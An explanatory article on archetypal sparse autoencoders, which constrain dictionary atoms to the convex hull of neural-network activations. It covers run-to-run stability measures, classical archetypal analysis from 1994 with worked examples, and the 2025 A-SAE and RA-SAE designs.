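# Archetypal sparse autoencoders: dictionaries restricted to the convex hull of the data

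## Sparse autoencoders and why two training runs disagree

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for analysing the internal activity of a neural network. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as a rabbit's ear or a legal citation. But a second training run on the same data often produces a rather different list. To address this, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed the archetypal SAE, a variant that builds every direction from data points, which limits how much the lists from separate runs can differ.

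### From activations to a sparse code

A neural network turns its input into a series of vectors, called activations. A language model computes one at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), and many vision models compute one for every patch of an image. In Pythia-160M, a small language model often used in this research, each activation is a list of 768 numbers. A single number seldom has a clear meaning, because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. If this is right, and only a few concepts are active on any one token, then a sparse combination of directions from a long list could describe the activation. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents this as the hope behind SAEs.

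An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a code z, a list of m non-negative coefficients, nearly all of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = b + z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + zₘDₘ

E is the encoder's weight matrix and b is a learned offset. The directions D₁ to Dₘ are called atoms and together form the dictionary D. Training adjusts E, D and b by gradient descent to reduce the average squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

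The TopK rule keeps the K largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* to train an SAE with 16 million atoms on GPT-4, and it is the usual baseline in work on archetypal SAEs. The older ReLU rule zeroes only the negative coefficients, so training needs an L1 penalty on the sum of the coefficients to make the code sparse. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) brought JumpReLU to SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*. It zeroes every coefficient below a learned threshold and leaves the rest unchanged.

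The usual measure of reconstruction is R², the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean activation. If guessing the mean leaves a total squared error of 50 and the SAE leaves 5, R² is 0.9. A high R² doesn't guarantee a meaningful dictionary. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with K = 1, which could reconstruct everything perfectly by having an atom for every possible direction, but would explain nothing.

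### Room for several good dictionaries

In 768 dimensions, any 768 linearly independent vectors can represent each activation exactly, and in only one way. An SAE with 32,768 atoms has about 43 for every dimension, so without a sparsity rule, infinitely many codes would fit each activation. The sparsity rule removes most of this freedom, but not all of it. Suppose, for example, that the activations lie evenly around a circle in two dimensions, and an SAE has four atoms and K = 1. Atoms pointing north, east, south and west give the lowest reconstruction error possible with four atoms. Atoms pointing north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west give the same error, but the two dictionaries have no atom in common.

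Classical theory gives conditions under which the freedom disappears. If every set of 2K atoms is linearly independent, then no activation has two different exact codes with K atoms each; Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, review this and related conditions. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, extend the argument to TopK SAEs. With zero reconstruction error and sufficiently varied data, two such SAEs must learn the same dictionary, up to the order and scale of the atoms. Real SAEs never reach zero error, so the theorem does not cover them. (Its demand for data is also enormous, though probably more than practice needs. For a toy dictionary of 16 atoms with K = 3 the formula asks for 940,800 specially chosen examples, and Song and colleagues recovered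 such a dictionary almost perfectly from 50,000 random ones.)

The ambiguity returns when an SAE has more atoms than the data has true directions. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 atoms for synthetic data with only 80 true directions, the learned atoms matched the truth with an average cosine of 0.95, but atoms from two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Several atoms could represent the same true direction about equally well, and the runs ended up with different ones. Disagreement between runs therefore does not prove that either is wrong. However, low reconstruction error does not prove that a run is right. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under a standard approximation of the loss, some zero-error solutions recover none of the true directions. And if two features always occur together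 in the data, reconstruction error alone cannot distinguish them.

Gradient descent can also stop at a solution that isn't the best available. Tang and colleagues give a small example with two true directions and two atoms. One atom points halfway between the directions and responds to both, while the other never activates (a "dead" atom). The error is well above zero, but the gradient is zero, so training stops there. A large dictionary has many such points, and the one a run reaches depends on its initialization.

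### Scoring agreement between two runs

Atoms come in no particular order, so atom 17 of one run may correspond to atom 9,004 of another. To compare two dictionaries, one first scales every atom to length one and computes the cosine between each atom of the first run and each atom of the second. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 the opposite direction. One then pairs the atoms one to one so that the total cosine is as large as possible. The average over the pairs is the stability:

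Stability(D, D′) = the maximum, over all one-to-one pairings, of (1/m) × the sum of the m paired cosines

Trying every pairing is impractical for more than a few atoms. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing in time that grows with the cube of the number of atoms, which is still slow for large dictionaries. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, needed eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory to match 131,000 atoms.

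Take two runs with three atoms each, in two dimensions and already scaled to length one. Their cosines are:

| | B1 = (0, 1) | B2 = (1, 0) | B3 = (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 = (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 = (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| A3 = (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The best of the six possible pairings matches A1 with B3, A2 with B2 and A3 with B1, for a total of 0 + 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, so the stability is 1.8/3 = 0.6. Pairing both sets of identical vectors, A1 with B2 and A3 with B1, leaves A2 with B3 and gives a lower total of 1 + 1 − 0.6 = 1.4. Some papers report one minus the stability, a distance of 0.4.

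A looser score drops the one-to-one rule and matches each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other run. The atoms of run A then score 1, 0.8 and 1, an average of 0.93, because two of them can match B2. Starting from run B, the average is 0.67, since nothing in run A resembles B3. Song and colleagues keep the one-to-one rule but ignore the sign of the cosine, so opposite directions count as a match, and their version gives 0.87. The same two dictionaries can therefore score from 0.6 to 0.93. The gaps are usually much smaller for real dictionaries, where most atoms' one-to-one partners are also their nearest neighbours. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues checked this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) and found nearly identical sets of matched features under one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching.

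The average also doesn't show how much match quality varies between atoms. A stability of 0.5 could mean that half the atoms have exact matches in the other run and the rest have none, or that every atom has a mediocre match.

### What can differ between runs

Two runs of the same training program can differ in their initial weights, batch order, and data sample. A random seed determines the initial weights, where gradient descent begins. Batch order is the sequence in which training presents the data, and changing it changes the path the weights take, since each small batch moves them a little. Fel and colleagues varied the data sample by changing 5% or 10% of the dataset, while Wang and colleagues compared SAEs they had trained on two separate text collections, the Pile and Dolma.

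A stability score is hard to interpret without knowing what varied between the runs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the main papers differ on this. Most varied the initial weights and held the batch order fixed. The archetypal experiments varied the batch order and the encoder's initial weights, but started every archetypal dictionary from the same point. If two runs already agree at the first step, their final agreement is much weaker evidence of stability than if they had started from different dictionaries.

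### The evidence up to early 2025

Early studies of fairly small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 found that different seeds shared more than 90% of their features. EleutherAI later compared two TopK SAEs and reported that only 53% of the atoms in one had a close counterpart in the other.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, January 2025) is the fuller study, and it isolated the effect of the initial weights. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 atoms on the output of one feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens of text. They changed only the seed between runs, keeping the data and its order the same. They ran the Hungarian matching twice, once on the encoder's vectors and once on the decoder's. A feature counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this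 fairly strict test, two runs shared 42% of their features.

The cosines fell into two groups, with roughly half the atoms closely matched and the rest paired with nearly unrelated atoms. Adding more runs increased the share of matched atoms only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of a typical run's atoms still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some never would. In the largest model studied, Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 atoms, the shared portion fell to 30%.

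Agreement between runs was lower for larger dictionaries and for SAEs with a larger K. Longer training raised agreement, so some of the measured disagreement may be due to unfinished training. Agreement was higher for ReLU SAEs with the L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. In the published version, Paulo and Belrose (2026) suggest that TopK's abrupt cut-off may make the optimisation problem harder.

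Song and colleagues found the reverse, with TopK more stable than ReLU and an average cosine of about 0.80 between TopK runs on Pythia-160M. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because an average cosine is more forgiving than a share above a strict cut-off, and Song and colleagues used a smaller dictionary and picked the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Whether TopK or ReLU is more stable remained in dispute.

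Some of the unmatched atoms were meaningful. One run had an atom for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automated test scored that description 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy. The atom it was paired with in the other run responded to odd characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. A researcher with only the second SAE might never have learned of the first feature. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

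That matters because some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model to verify safety properties, for instance that it will never lie. A list that omits different features on each run cannot support such a check. Others label atoms and then amplify or suppress them to change a model's behaviour. If the atoms change with the seed, the labels describe the training run as much as the network, and someone has to redo the labelling for every new SAE. The cosine between matched atoms does seem to track meaning. When Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched atoms' descriptions from 1 to 10, pairs with cosines above about 0.58 averaged 8.3 and those with the lowest cosines averaged 1.7.

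*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes consistency between runs as a prerequisite for recovering any true set of concepts. Consistency is not sufficient, however, because a method that returned the same arbitrary dictionary every time would have a perfect stability of 1.

### Restricting where an atom can lie

An ordinary SAE can place an atom anywhere in activation space. This freedom may be part of why training runs disagree. One way to limit it is to tie the atoms to the data, which the archetypal method does using a few ideas from geometry.

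A convex combination of points is a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that sum to one. For example, weighting the points (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 gives (1.5, 1). The convex hull is the set of all such averages, which here is the triangle with the three points as its corners. The conic hull is the set of combinations whose weights are non-negative but need not sum to one. It therefore also contains points outside the triangle, such as (3, 3), which is 1.5 times the third point, and (0.5, 0.5), which lies between the triangle and the origin. The point (−1, 1) is in neither hull, because reaching it would take a negative weight.

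An SAE's coefficients are non-negative but need not sum to one, so its reconstructions, ignoring the offset b, lie in the conic hull of its atoms. Fel and colleagues point out that if every atom lies in the convex hull of the data, then every reconstruction lies in the conic hull of the data.

A real dataset may hold hundreds of millions of activations, too many to average over directly, so the k-means algorithm is used to summarize them with a smaller set of points. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each data point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the centres settle. The final centres are called centroids. If the three points above formed a single cluster, its centroid would be about (1.33, 1.33), which is their convex combination with weights of one third each. Because every centroid is an average of data points, it lies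 inside the convex hull of the data, and so does any weighted average of centroids.

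## Archetypal analysis in statistics, from 1994

*Archetypal Analysis* (Cutler and Breiman, 1994) introduced the rule that a summary point must be a weighted average of data points. The method came out of work on air pollution. Computer models of ozone took about 24 hours to simulate one day, so a typical project could cover only a few days, and researchers wanted those days to represent all the others. The method finds a few extreme examples, called archetypes, and describes every data point as a mixture of them.

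The 1994 paper illustrated archetypal analysis with six head measurements from each of 200 Swiss soldiers, which the army wanted for designing face masks. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to find the main patterns in such data, gave patterns that matched no possible head. Some included a negative distance between two points on the head, which an average of real heads cannot have.

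### Two sets of weights

Let x₁ to xₙ be the data points and a₁ to aₚ the archetypes. Each archetype is a convex combination of data points, and each data point has an approximation x̂ᵢ that is a convex combination of archetypes:

aₖ = wₖ₁x₁ + wₖ₂x₂ + … + wₖₙxₙ, with every wₖⱼ ≥ 0 and wₖ₁ + … + wₖₙ = 1

x̂ᵢ = sᵢ₁a₁ + sᵢ₂a₂ + … + sᵢₚaₚ, with every sᵢₖ ≥ 0 and sᵢ₁ + … + sᵢₚ = 1

The method chooses both sets of weights to minimize the total squared error:

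‖x₁ − x̂₁‖² + ‖x₂ − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖²

In SAE terms, the archetypes are the atoms and the s weights are the codes. The rule on w keeps the archetypes inside the convex hull of the data, and the rule on s keeps every approximation inside the convex hull of the archetypes. A data point inside this smaller hull has zero error. The best approximation of a point outside it is the nearest point of the hull, which often lies on an edge or face and so needs only a few archetypes. The codes therefore tend to be sparse even without a sparsity penalty. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal et al., 2014) draws this link to dictionary learning.

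For the pollution problem, Cutler and Breiman fitted three archetypes to nine measurements from each of 330 days in the Los Angeles Basin. One archetype was a typical hot summer day, with more ozone than about 92% of the real days, and the summer days clustered near it.

### Fitting the archetypes step by step

Finding both sets of weights at once is hard, because the error can have many local minima. If either set stays fixed, however, finding the best values for the other is a convex problem, in which every local minimum is also a global one. Cutler and Breiman therefore alternate between the two:

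1. Pick p data points at random as the starting archetypes.
2. Hold the archetypes fixed. For each data point, find the code that brings its approximation as close as possible.
3. Hold the codes fixed and update one archetype at a time. Subtract from each data point what the other archetypes contribute, and divide the remainder by the weight of the archetype in question. This gives the position at which the archetype would reproduce that data point exactly. Average these positions, weighting each by the square of the archetype's weight in the code, and move the archetype to the point of the data's hull nearest to that average. Cycle through the archetypes until they settle.
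4. Return to step 2, and stop when the error barely falls.

No step can raise the error. If the data points are (0, 0), (6, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1), and two archetypes start at (3, 1) and (6, 0), the data points at those two positions have no error. The best approximation of (0, 0) is the first archetype, (3, 1), with a squared error of 10. The best approximation of (3, −1) is (3.6, 0.8), a mix of 80% of the first archetype and 20% of the second, with a squared error of 3.6, so the total is 13.6.

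In step 3, the average for the first archetype is (1.68, 0.08). This lies inside the hull of the data, so the archetype moves there. The average for the second is (6.09, −0.20), which is just outside the hull. The nearest allowed point is (6, 0), so the second archetype stays where it is. With new codes the error falls to 4.84, and further rounds continue in the same direction:

| | First archetype | Second archetype | Total squared error |
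|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 1) | (6, 0) | 13.6 |
| After one round | (1.68, 0.08) | (6, 0) | 4.84 |
| After two rounds | (0.83, 0.00) | (6, 0) | 2.68 |
| Limit | (0, 0) | (6, 0) | 2 |

No pair of archetypes does better than the limit, because no straight line of any kind comes closer to the four points.

### From the mean to the edge of the data

With a single archetype, every data point has the same approximation. The point with the smallest total squared distance to the data is the mean, which lies in the hull, so the mean is the best archetype. In the example, the mean is (3, 0) and the error is 20.

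When there is more than one archetype but fewer archetypes than data points on the boundary of the data's convex hull, at least one best set of archetypes lies entirely on that boundary. Cutler and Breiman prove this by moving an archetype that is strictly inside the hull directly away from another archetype until it reaches the boundary. Its old position is now on the line between its new position and the other archetype, so the new archetypes can still form every mixture the old ones could, as well as some new ones. The error therefore can't go up, and it usually goes down. If there are as many archetypes as boundary points, the boundary points themselves can serve as archetypes, and the error is zero.

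The argument depends on the rule that each code's weights sum to one. If a code could give an archetype a weight of 1.5, an archetype at (4, 0) could reconstruct the point (6, 0) exactly, so fitting that point would not push the archetype outward.

### What other methods let an atom be

Several older and newer methods fit the same template, in which each data point is approximately a weighted sum of a few atoms. They differ in their rules for the atoms and the codes:

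| Method | An atom can be | A code can be |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | any direction at right angles to the others | any numbers, including negative ones |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | any vector without negative entries | any non-negative numbers |
| k-means | the mean of one cluster | a single 1, with zeros elsewhere |
| Convex NMF | any weighted average of data points | any non-negative numbers |
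| Archetypal analysis | any weighted average of data points | non-negative numbers that sum to one |

On the four example points, PCA finds the horizontal direction through the mean and has an error of 2, the same as two archetypes. But its atom is a direction of variation, not an example of anything in the data, and its code for (0, 0) is −3. The best two-cluster k-means solution has an error of 8. It puts one end point in its own cluster and groups the other three around a centre such as (4, 0). NMF doesn't apply because the point (3, −1) has a negative entry.

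Mørup and Hansen (2010), in *Archetypal Analysis for Machine Learning*, compared archetypal analysis with PCA, NMF and k-means on 2,429 small photographs of faces. PCA gave patterns that ran from coarse to fine detail, NMF gave parts of faces, and k-means gave typical, rather anonymous faces. The archetypes were also whole faces, but more distinct from one another. Archetypes were again more distinct than k-means atoms in a collection of 1,500 research papers, where the average angle between atoms was 73° for k-means, 80° for archetypal analysis and 84° for NMF. Archetypal analysis captured more of the variation in the faces than k-means did, but less than PCA or NMF because its constraints are stricter.

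### Known weaknesses and their remedies

The alternating algorithm can stop at a poor solution. In the example, if the archetypes start at (3, 1) and (3, −1), neither moves, and the error stays at 18 instead of falling to 2. Cutler and Breiman ran the algorithm from 500 random starts on each of three datasets. With two archetypes, every run reached the best known solution. With five, 73% of runs ended in a local minimum for the soldiers' heads, 45% for the pollution data and 76% for temperature curves from a fusion reactor. Their remedy was to run the algorithm many times and keep the best result.

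Better starting points also help. Cutler and Breiman warned against starting points that are too close together, and Mørup and Hansen proposed the FurthestSum procedure to avoid them. It picks one data point at random, then repeatedly adds the point with the largest total distance to those already chosen. At the end it discards the random first point and picks a replacement the same way. On the four example points it always chooses (0, 0) and (6, 0), the best pair.

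Even so, different runs can produce different archetypes, and users of the method check for this much as SAE researchers now do. In *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis*, Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues (2025) recommend fitting the model repeatedly, matching the archetypes from different runs and measuring how close they are. In their example of an image of Indiana farmland with 200 wavelengths per pixel, repeated runs gave consistent results with up to six archetypes and unreliable results with more.

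Outliers are a second problem, since the method looks for extremes. Suppose a faulty instrument adds a fifth point at (3, 20) to the example. The best two archetypes are then (3, −1) and (3, 20), which no longer capture the horizontal spread that the first solution did. Robust versions limit the influence of large errors. For instance, *Fast and Robust Archetypal Analysis for Representation Learning* (Chen, Mairal and Harchaoui, 2014) uses a loss that grows more slowly than the squared error once the error is large.

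Archetypes also change when their number, p, changes. PCA keeps its first component when a second is added, but the single best archetype in the example, (3, 0), is not in the best pair. The choice of p therefore affects what every archetype means, and Alcacer and colleagues report that no method for choosing it is generally accepted.

The last problem is the amount of computation, because every archetype needs one weight for every data point. With 32,000 archetypes and 100 million activations, that makes 3.2 trillion weights. Fitting five archetypes to 330 days took Cutler and Breiman 13.4 seconds per run on a 1990s workstation. Chen and colleagues suggest that the lack of an efficient public implementation may have severely limited the method's use. Mørup and Hansen replaced the exact solution of each step with small gradient steps, whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number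 of data points, dimensions and archetypes. They also noted that archetypes can be built from a smaller set of candidate points, which they chose with FurthestSum, a method that finds points at the edge of the data.

### Relaxing one rule or the other

The true pure types may lie outside the hull of the data. If every water sample from a river contains two pollutants, no average of the samples can equal either pollutant alone. In *Archetypal analysis for machine learning and data mining*, Mørup and Hansen (2012) therefore relaxed the rule on archetypes. The weights wₖⱼ must still be non-negative, but they can sum to anything from 1 − δ to 1 + δ, for some small δ.

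This lets an archetype move toward or away from the origin. With δ = 0.1, the archetype at (6, 0) could move out as far as (6.6, 0), but the one at (0, 0) could not move at all. Subtracting the mean first would put the two at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and both could then move outward by 0.3. So how far δ lets an archetype move depends on where the origin is. Alcacer and colleagues add that δ needs tuning and that the right value may differ between archetypes.

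Later relaxations measure each archetype's distance from the hull instead. Javadi and Montanari (2017), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Archetypal Analysis*, allow archetypes outside the hull but penalize their distance from it, balancing this penalty against the reconstruction error. Another variant, near-convex archetypal analysis, sets a maximum distance.

*Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) describes convex NMF, which keeps every atom a convex combination of data points but drops the rule that codes sum to one, requiring only that they be non-negative. The archetypal SAE of Fel and colleagues makes the same choice, so in this respect it is closer to convex NMF than to the 1994 method.

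Convex NMF's atoms tend to resemble the centres of clusters rather than extremes. Ding and colleagues demonstrated this on a small dataset of seven points in five dimensions, which k-means divides into two clusters. After scaling every vector to length one, they measured the distance between each method's pair of atoms and the pair of k-means centroids. It was 0.08 for convex NMF and 0.53 for semi-NMF, a version that allows any atoms. Both algorithms start from k-means clusters, so the starting point alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Convex NMF fit the data less closely, with a residual of 0.309, about a tenth higher than the 0.279 for both semi-NMF and the best possible factorization with two atoms.

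### Archetypal analysis as an autoencoder

Archetypal analysis approximates the data matrix X, whose rows are the data points, by the product SWX. The rows of S and W are weights. WX is the dictionary, with the archetypes as its rows, and S holds the codes. In *Archetypal Analysis as an Autoencoder*, Bauckhage, Kersting and colleagues (2015) pointed out that this maps the data onto itself through an intermediate code, as an autoencoder does.

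They also made the fitting two to three orders of magnitude faster than earlier algorithms by using the Frank-Wolfe method. To update a code at step t, the method finds the archetype whose increased weight would reduce the error fastest, and shifts a fraction 2/(t + 2) of the total weight to it. The other weights shrink in proportion, so the code stays non-negative and still sums to one. After only a few steps, a code has only a few non-zero entries.

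In a test, Bauckhage and colleagues cut four photographs into 3,844 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each treated as a list of 256 numbers. They fitted between 4 and 1,024 archetypes to the patches and used them to rebuild a photograph that was not in the fitting data. Many of the archetypes looked like edges, with very bright pixels next to very dark ones, as expected, since such patches are extremes of the data. The rebuilt photograph looked better with more archetypes, though the evidence is pictures rather than error figures.

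This dictionary had 1,024 archetypes in 256 dimensions, so it was overcomplete, like an SAE's. But it had no trained encoder, so each new patch required its own optimization to find a code. Wedenborg, Dorszewski and colleagues (2026) later applied the classical method to neural networks in *Explaining Latent Representations of Neural Networks with Archetypal Analysis*. They fitted archetypes to the layers of image classifiers and described the archetypes as robust.

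### Pure examples make the archetypes unique

The data determine the archetypes completely when each of p pure types appears in the data at least once, every other data point is an exact mixture of them, and no pure type is a mixture of the others. The corners of the data's hull are then the p pure types. Any p archetypes with zero error must lie inside this hull, and their own hull must contain all the data, so the two hulls are the same. They therefore have the same corners, so the archetypes must be the pure types.

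The condition that pure examples occur in the data is called separability. Damle and Sun (2014), in *A geometric approach to archetypal analysis and non-negative matrix factorization*, give two cases where researchers commonly assume it. In satellite images that record many wavelengths, it means that every material on the ground has at least one pixel showing only that material. In collections of documents, it means that every topic has at least one word that appears only in documents on that topic.

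Under this condition, finding archetypes no longer requires the alternating algorithm. Damle and Sun pick a random direction and find the data points that lie farthest along it at either end. These points are always corners of the hull, so repeating this with enough random directions finds all the corners. The number of directions needed depends on the number of corners and how far they stick out, but not on the number of data points. By their formula, if there are ten equally prominent corners, 31 directions find all of them with a probability of at least 99%. If one corner is so blunt that it is the farthest point in only 0.1% of directions, reaching the same probability takes about 3,450 directions.

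Neural activations may not meet the condition. If a network represents several concepts at once on most tokens, as the superposition hypothesis holds, activations that contain only one concept may be rare.

A weaker result applies when the archetypes only approximate the data. In many factorizations, one can mix the atoms by multiplying them by an invertible matrix Q, undo the mixing by multiplying the codes by its inverse, and get exactly the same reconstruction from different atoms. Mørup and Hansen proved that archetypal analysis generally doesn't have this ambiguity. Alcacer and colleagues give the theorem with two conditions:

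- Each archetype uses at least one data point that no other archetype uses.
- For each archetype, at least one data point has a code that consists of that archetype alone.

The first condition ensures that Q has no negative entries, since a negative entry would give that data point a negative weight in one of the new archetypes. The second ensures that the inverse of Q has no negative entries either. When a matrix and its inverse both have no negative entries, the matrix can only reorder and rescale the archetypes, and the sum-to-one rules exclude rescaling. The 2010 version of the theorem stated only the first condition, but the proof needs both. The second condition again requires pure examples, but only the code has to be pure, and the data point need not equal the archetype.

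### The hull constraint alone is not enough

The theorem compares only solutions with the same reconstruction, but two sets of archetypes can have the same error and different reconstructions. This happens when three archetypes are fitted to the four corners of a square. A 90-degree rotation of the square leaves the set of corners unchanged but changes every triangle. Rotating a best-fitting triangle therefore gives a different triangle with the same error. Both satisfy the constraints, so even an algorithm that always finds the minimum error could return either one.

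Extra archetypes cause another kind of ambiguity. If the data form a triangle and there are four archetypes, three can lie at the corners, and the fourth then can't improve the fit. Alcacer and colleagues point out that surplus archetypes can lie anywhere in the hull.

The codes can be ambiguous even when the archetypes are fixed. With archetypes at all four corners of the square, the centre is the average of either pair of opposite corners. A point in d dimensions never requires more than d + 1 archetypes. When there are more than that, as with the 1,024 archetypes for image patches, the code can depend on the algorithm that computes it.

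The ambiguity is greater when the codes don't have to sum to one, as in convex NMF and the archetypal SAE. If the corners of the square are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), three atoms at a distance of 0.5 from the origin, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, lie well inside the hull of the data. Every data point lies between two neighbouring atoms, so a non-negative combination of those two reproduces it exactly. Three atoms at the same distance but at angles of 60°, 180° and 300° also reproduce every point exactly. Both dictionaries satisfy the hull constraint and use at most two atoms per data point, yet the stability between them is only 0.5.

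## The archetypal sparse autoencoder of February 2025

The archetypal SAE is almost the same as an ordinary SAE, except that it adds one rule from archetypal analysis, that every atom must be a weighted average of data points. Fel and colleagues designed it for vision models, released it in February 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. Most of the figures below concern DINOv2, a vision model from Meta that turns each patch of an image into an activation of 768 numbers.

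### A decoder made from data

In an ordinary SAE, gradient descent adjusts every number in the dictionary D directly. In an archetypal SAE (A-SAE), it adjusts a matrix of weights W, and the dictionary follows from the weights:

D = WA, where every entry of W is at least 0 and every row of W sums to 1

The rows of A are the activations, and each row of W holds the weights for one atom.

The rule applies only to the decoder, so it works with any existing SAE encoder, including TopK and JumpReLU. Fel and colleagues mostly used TopK. Their decoder has no offset b, so the reconstruction of the whole dataset is ZD.

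### Compared with the 1994 method

In their 2014 work on archetypal analysis, Chen and colleagues compared it with sparse coding, an older relative of the SAE. They concluded that the main difference was the rule that archetypes must be convex combinations of data points. The A-SAE brings that rule into sparse coding but doesn't adopt the other parts of archetypal analysis:

| | Archetypal analysis (1994) | A-SAE (2025) |
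|---|---|---|
| An atom is | a weighted average of data points | a weighted average of data points or, in practice, of cluster centroids |
| A code has | non-negative weights that sum to one | non-negative weights with any sum, at most K of them non-zero with TopK |
| A code comes from | a separate optimization for each data point | one pass through a trained encoder |
| Number of atoms | usually a handful | several times the number of dimensions |
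| Fitting | alternates between codes and archetypes | adjusts encoder and weights together by gradient descent |

The rule on codes makes the biggest difference. An A-SAE's codes can stretch an atom, so reconstruction depends almost entirely on the atom's direction, not its length. The atoms therefore need not be extreme examples at the edge of the data, as archetypes are. They are "archetypal" in the sense that they are averages of data.

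The position of the origin also matters for an A-SAE, which can learn a different dictionary depending on whether the data were centred first. Alcacer and colleagues note that shifting all the data, or rescaling it by a common factor, leaves the weights in archetypal analysis unchanged. If every data point moves by (10, 0), so does every archetype and every average of archetypes. But if an SAE's code sums to 1.5, the reconstruction moves by (15, 0) while the data move by only (10, 0), so the old code no longer fits.

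Fel and colleagues report that they standardized the data, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Brzozowski and Chung later found that neither the public notebook nor the code library does this.

### From 250 million activations to 32,000 centroids

The formula D = WA needs one weight for every pairing of an atom with an activation. ImageNet has about 1.28 million images, and DINOv2 divides each into 196 patches, which gives about 250 million activations. For a dictionary of 3,840 atoms, W would have about 960 billion entries and take up nearly four terabytes at 32-bit precision. Training would also have to multiply W by the entire set of activations at every step.

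Archetypal analysis had never worked at such a scale. In one of the larger earlier applications, Chen and colleagues fitted 1,024 archetypes to 200,000 image descriptors, which takes about 205 million weights. Their computing time grew roughly linearly with the number of data points and faster than linearly with the number of archetypes.

In principle, one could shrink A without losing anything. Every point in the convex hull is an average of the hull's corners, so the corners alone would be enough. But finding them all is impractical in 768 dimensions. Fel and colleagues instead run k-means on the whole dataset and keep 32,000 centroids, each standing for about 7,800 activations on average. The centroids form a fixed matrix C of candidate points, and the dictionary becomes:

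D = WC

Training changes W but never C. The atoms still lie in the convex hull of the data, but they can no longer reach all of it, since the centroids usually lie inside its boundary. In their blog post *Archetypal SAEs*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this loses some coverage.

To make up for this, they add a small correction to each atom:

D = WC + Λ

In the relaxed archetypal SAE (RA-SAE), each row of Λ is a vector that moves one atom a short distance in any direction, and the relaxation bound δ limits its length. The relaxation Mørup and Hansen introduced in 2012 could only move an archetype toward or away from the origin, whereas Λ can also move it sideways.

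### Five ways to choose the candidate points

K-means was one of five methods that Fel and colleagues tried for reducing A to C:

- **K-means** replaces each cluster of activations with its mean.
- **Local outlier factor** compares how crowded the surroundings of a point are with those of its neighbours, and so identifies unusual points.
- **Isolation forest** splits the data at random, over and over. Points that end up alone after only a few splits count as outliers.
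- **One-class SVM** learns a boundary around the dense regions of the data.
- **Convex hull in reduced dimensions** keeps only the ten main directions of variation from PCA and finds the corners of the hull there.

In a comparison of the methods on DINOv2, using an A-SAE without the correction Λ, k-means performed best. Classical archetypal analysis instead looks for extremes, and Mørup and Hansen had chosen their candidate points from the edge of the data. The k-means candidates probably did well because an SAE's codes can stretch short atoms, so the candidates need to cover many directions but don't need to be far out. Averaging also removes some of the noise in individual activations, whereas a point may be a corner of the hull only because of noise. The comparison covered one vision model and left out the relaxed version, so it doesn't establish that k-means is best for language models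 or for the relaxed version.

### More parameters, but fewer possible atoms

Replacing the data with centroids makes W about 7,800 times smaller. It is still much larger than the decoder it replaces:

| Part | Size | Numbers | Trained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free decoder of an ordinary SAE | 3,840 × 768 | 2.9 million | yes |
| Weights W | 3,840 × 32,000 | 122.9 million | yes |
| Candidate points C | 32,000 × 768 | 24.6 million | no |
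| Correction Λ | 3,840 × 768 | 2.9 million | yes |

Including the encoder's 2.9 million parameters, an RA-SAE has about 129 million trainable parameters, compared with 5.9 million for an ordinary SAE of the same width. The ratio of W's parameters to a free decoder's is the number of centroids divided by the number of activation dimensions, regardless of the number of atoms. This ratio is about 42 for DINOv2 and about 16 for ConvNeXt, another vision model in the experiments, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions.

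W has over 40 times as many parameters as a free decoder but can produce only some of the dictionaries that a free decoder can. The 32,000 weights in a row of W determine only the 768 coordinates of one atom, and many different rows produce the same atom. Any point in the hull of the centroids can be written as a weighted average of at most 769 of them, so most of the weights could always be zero.

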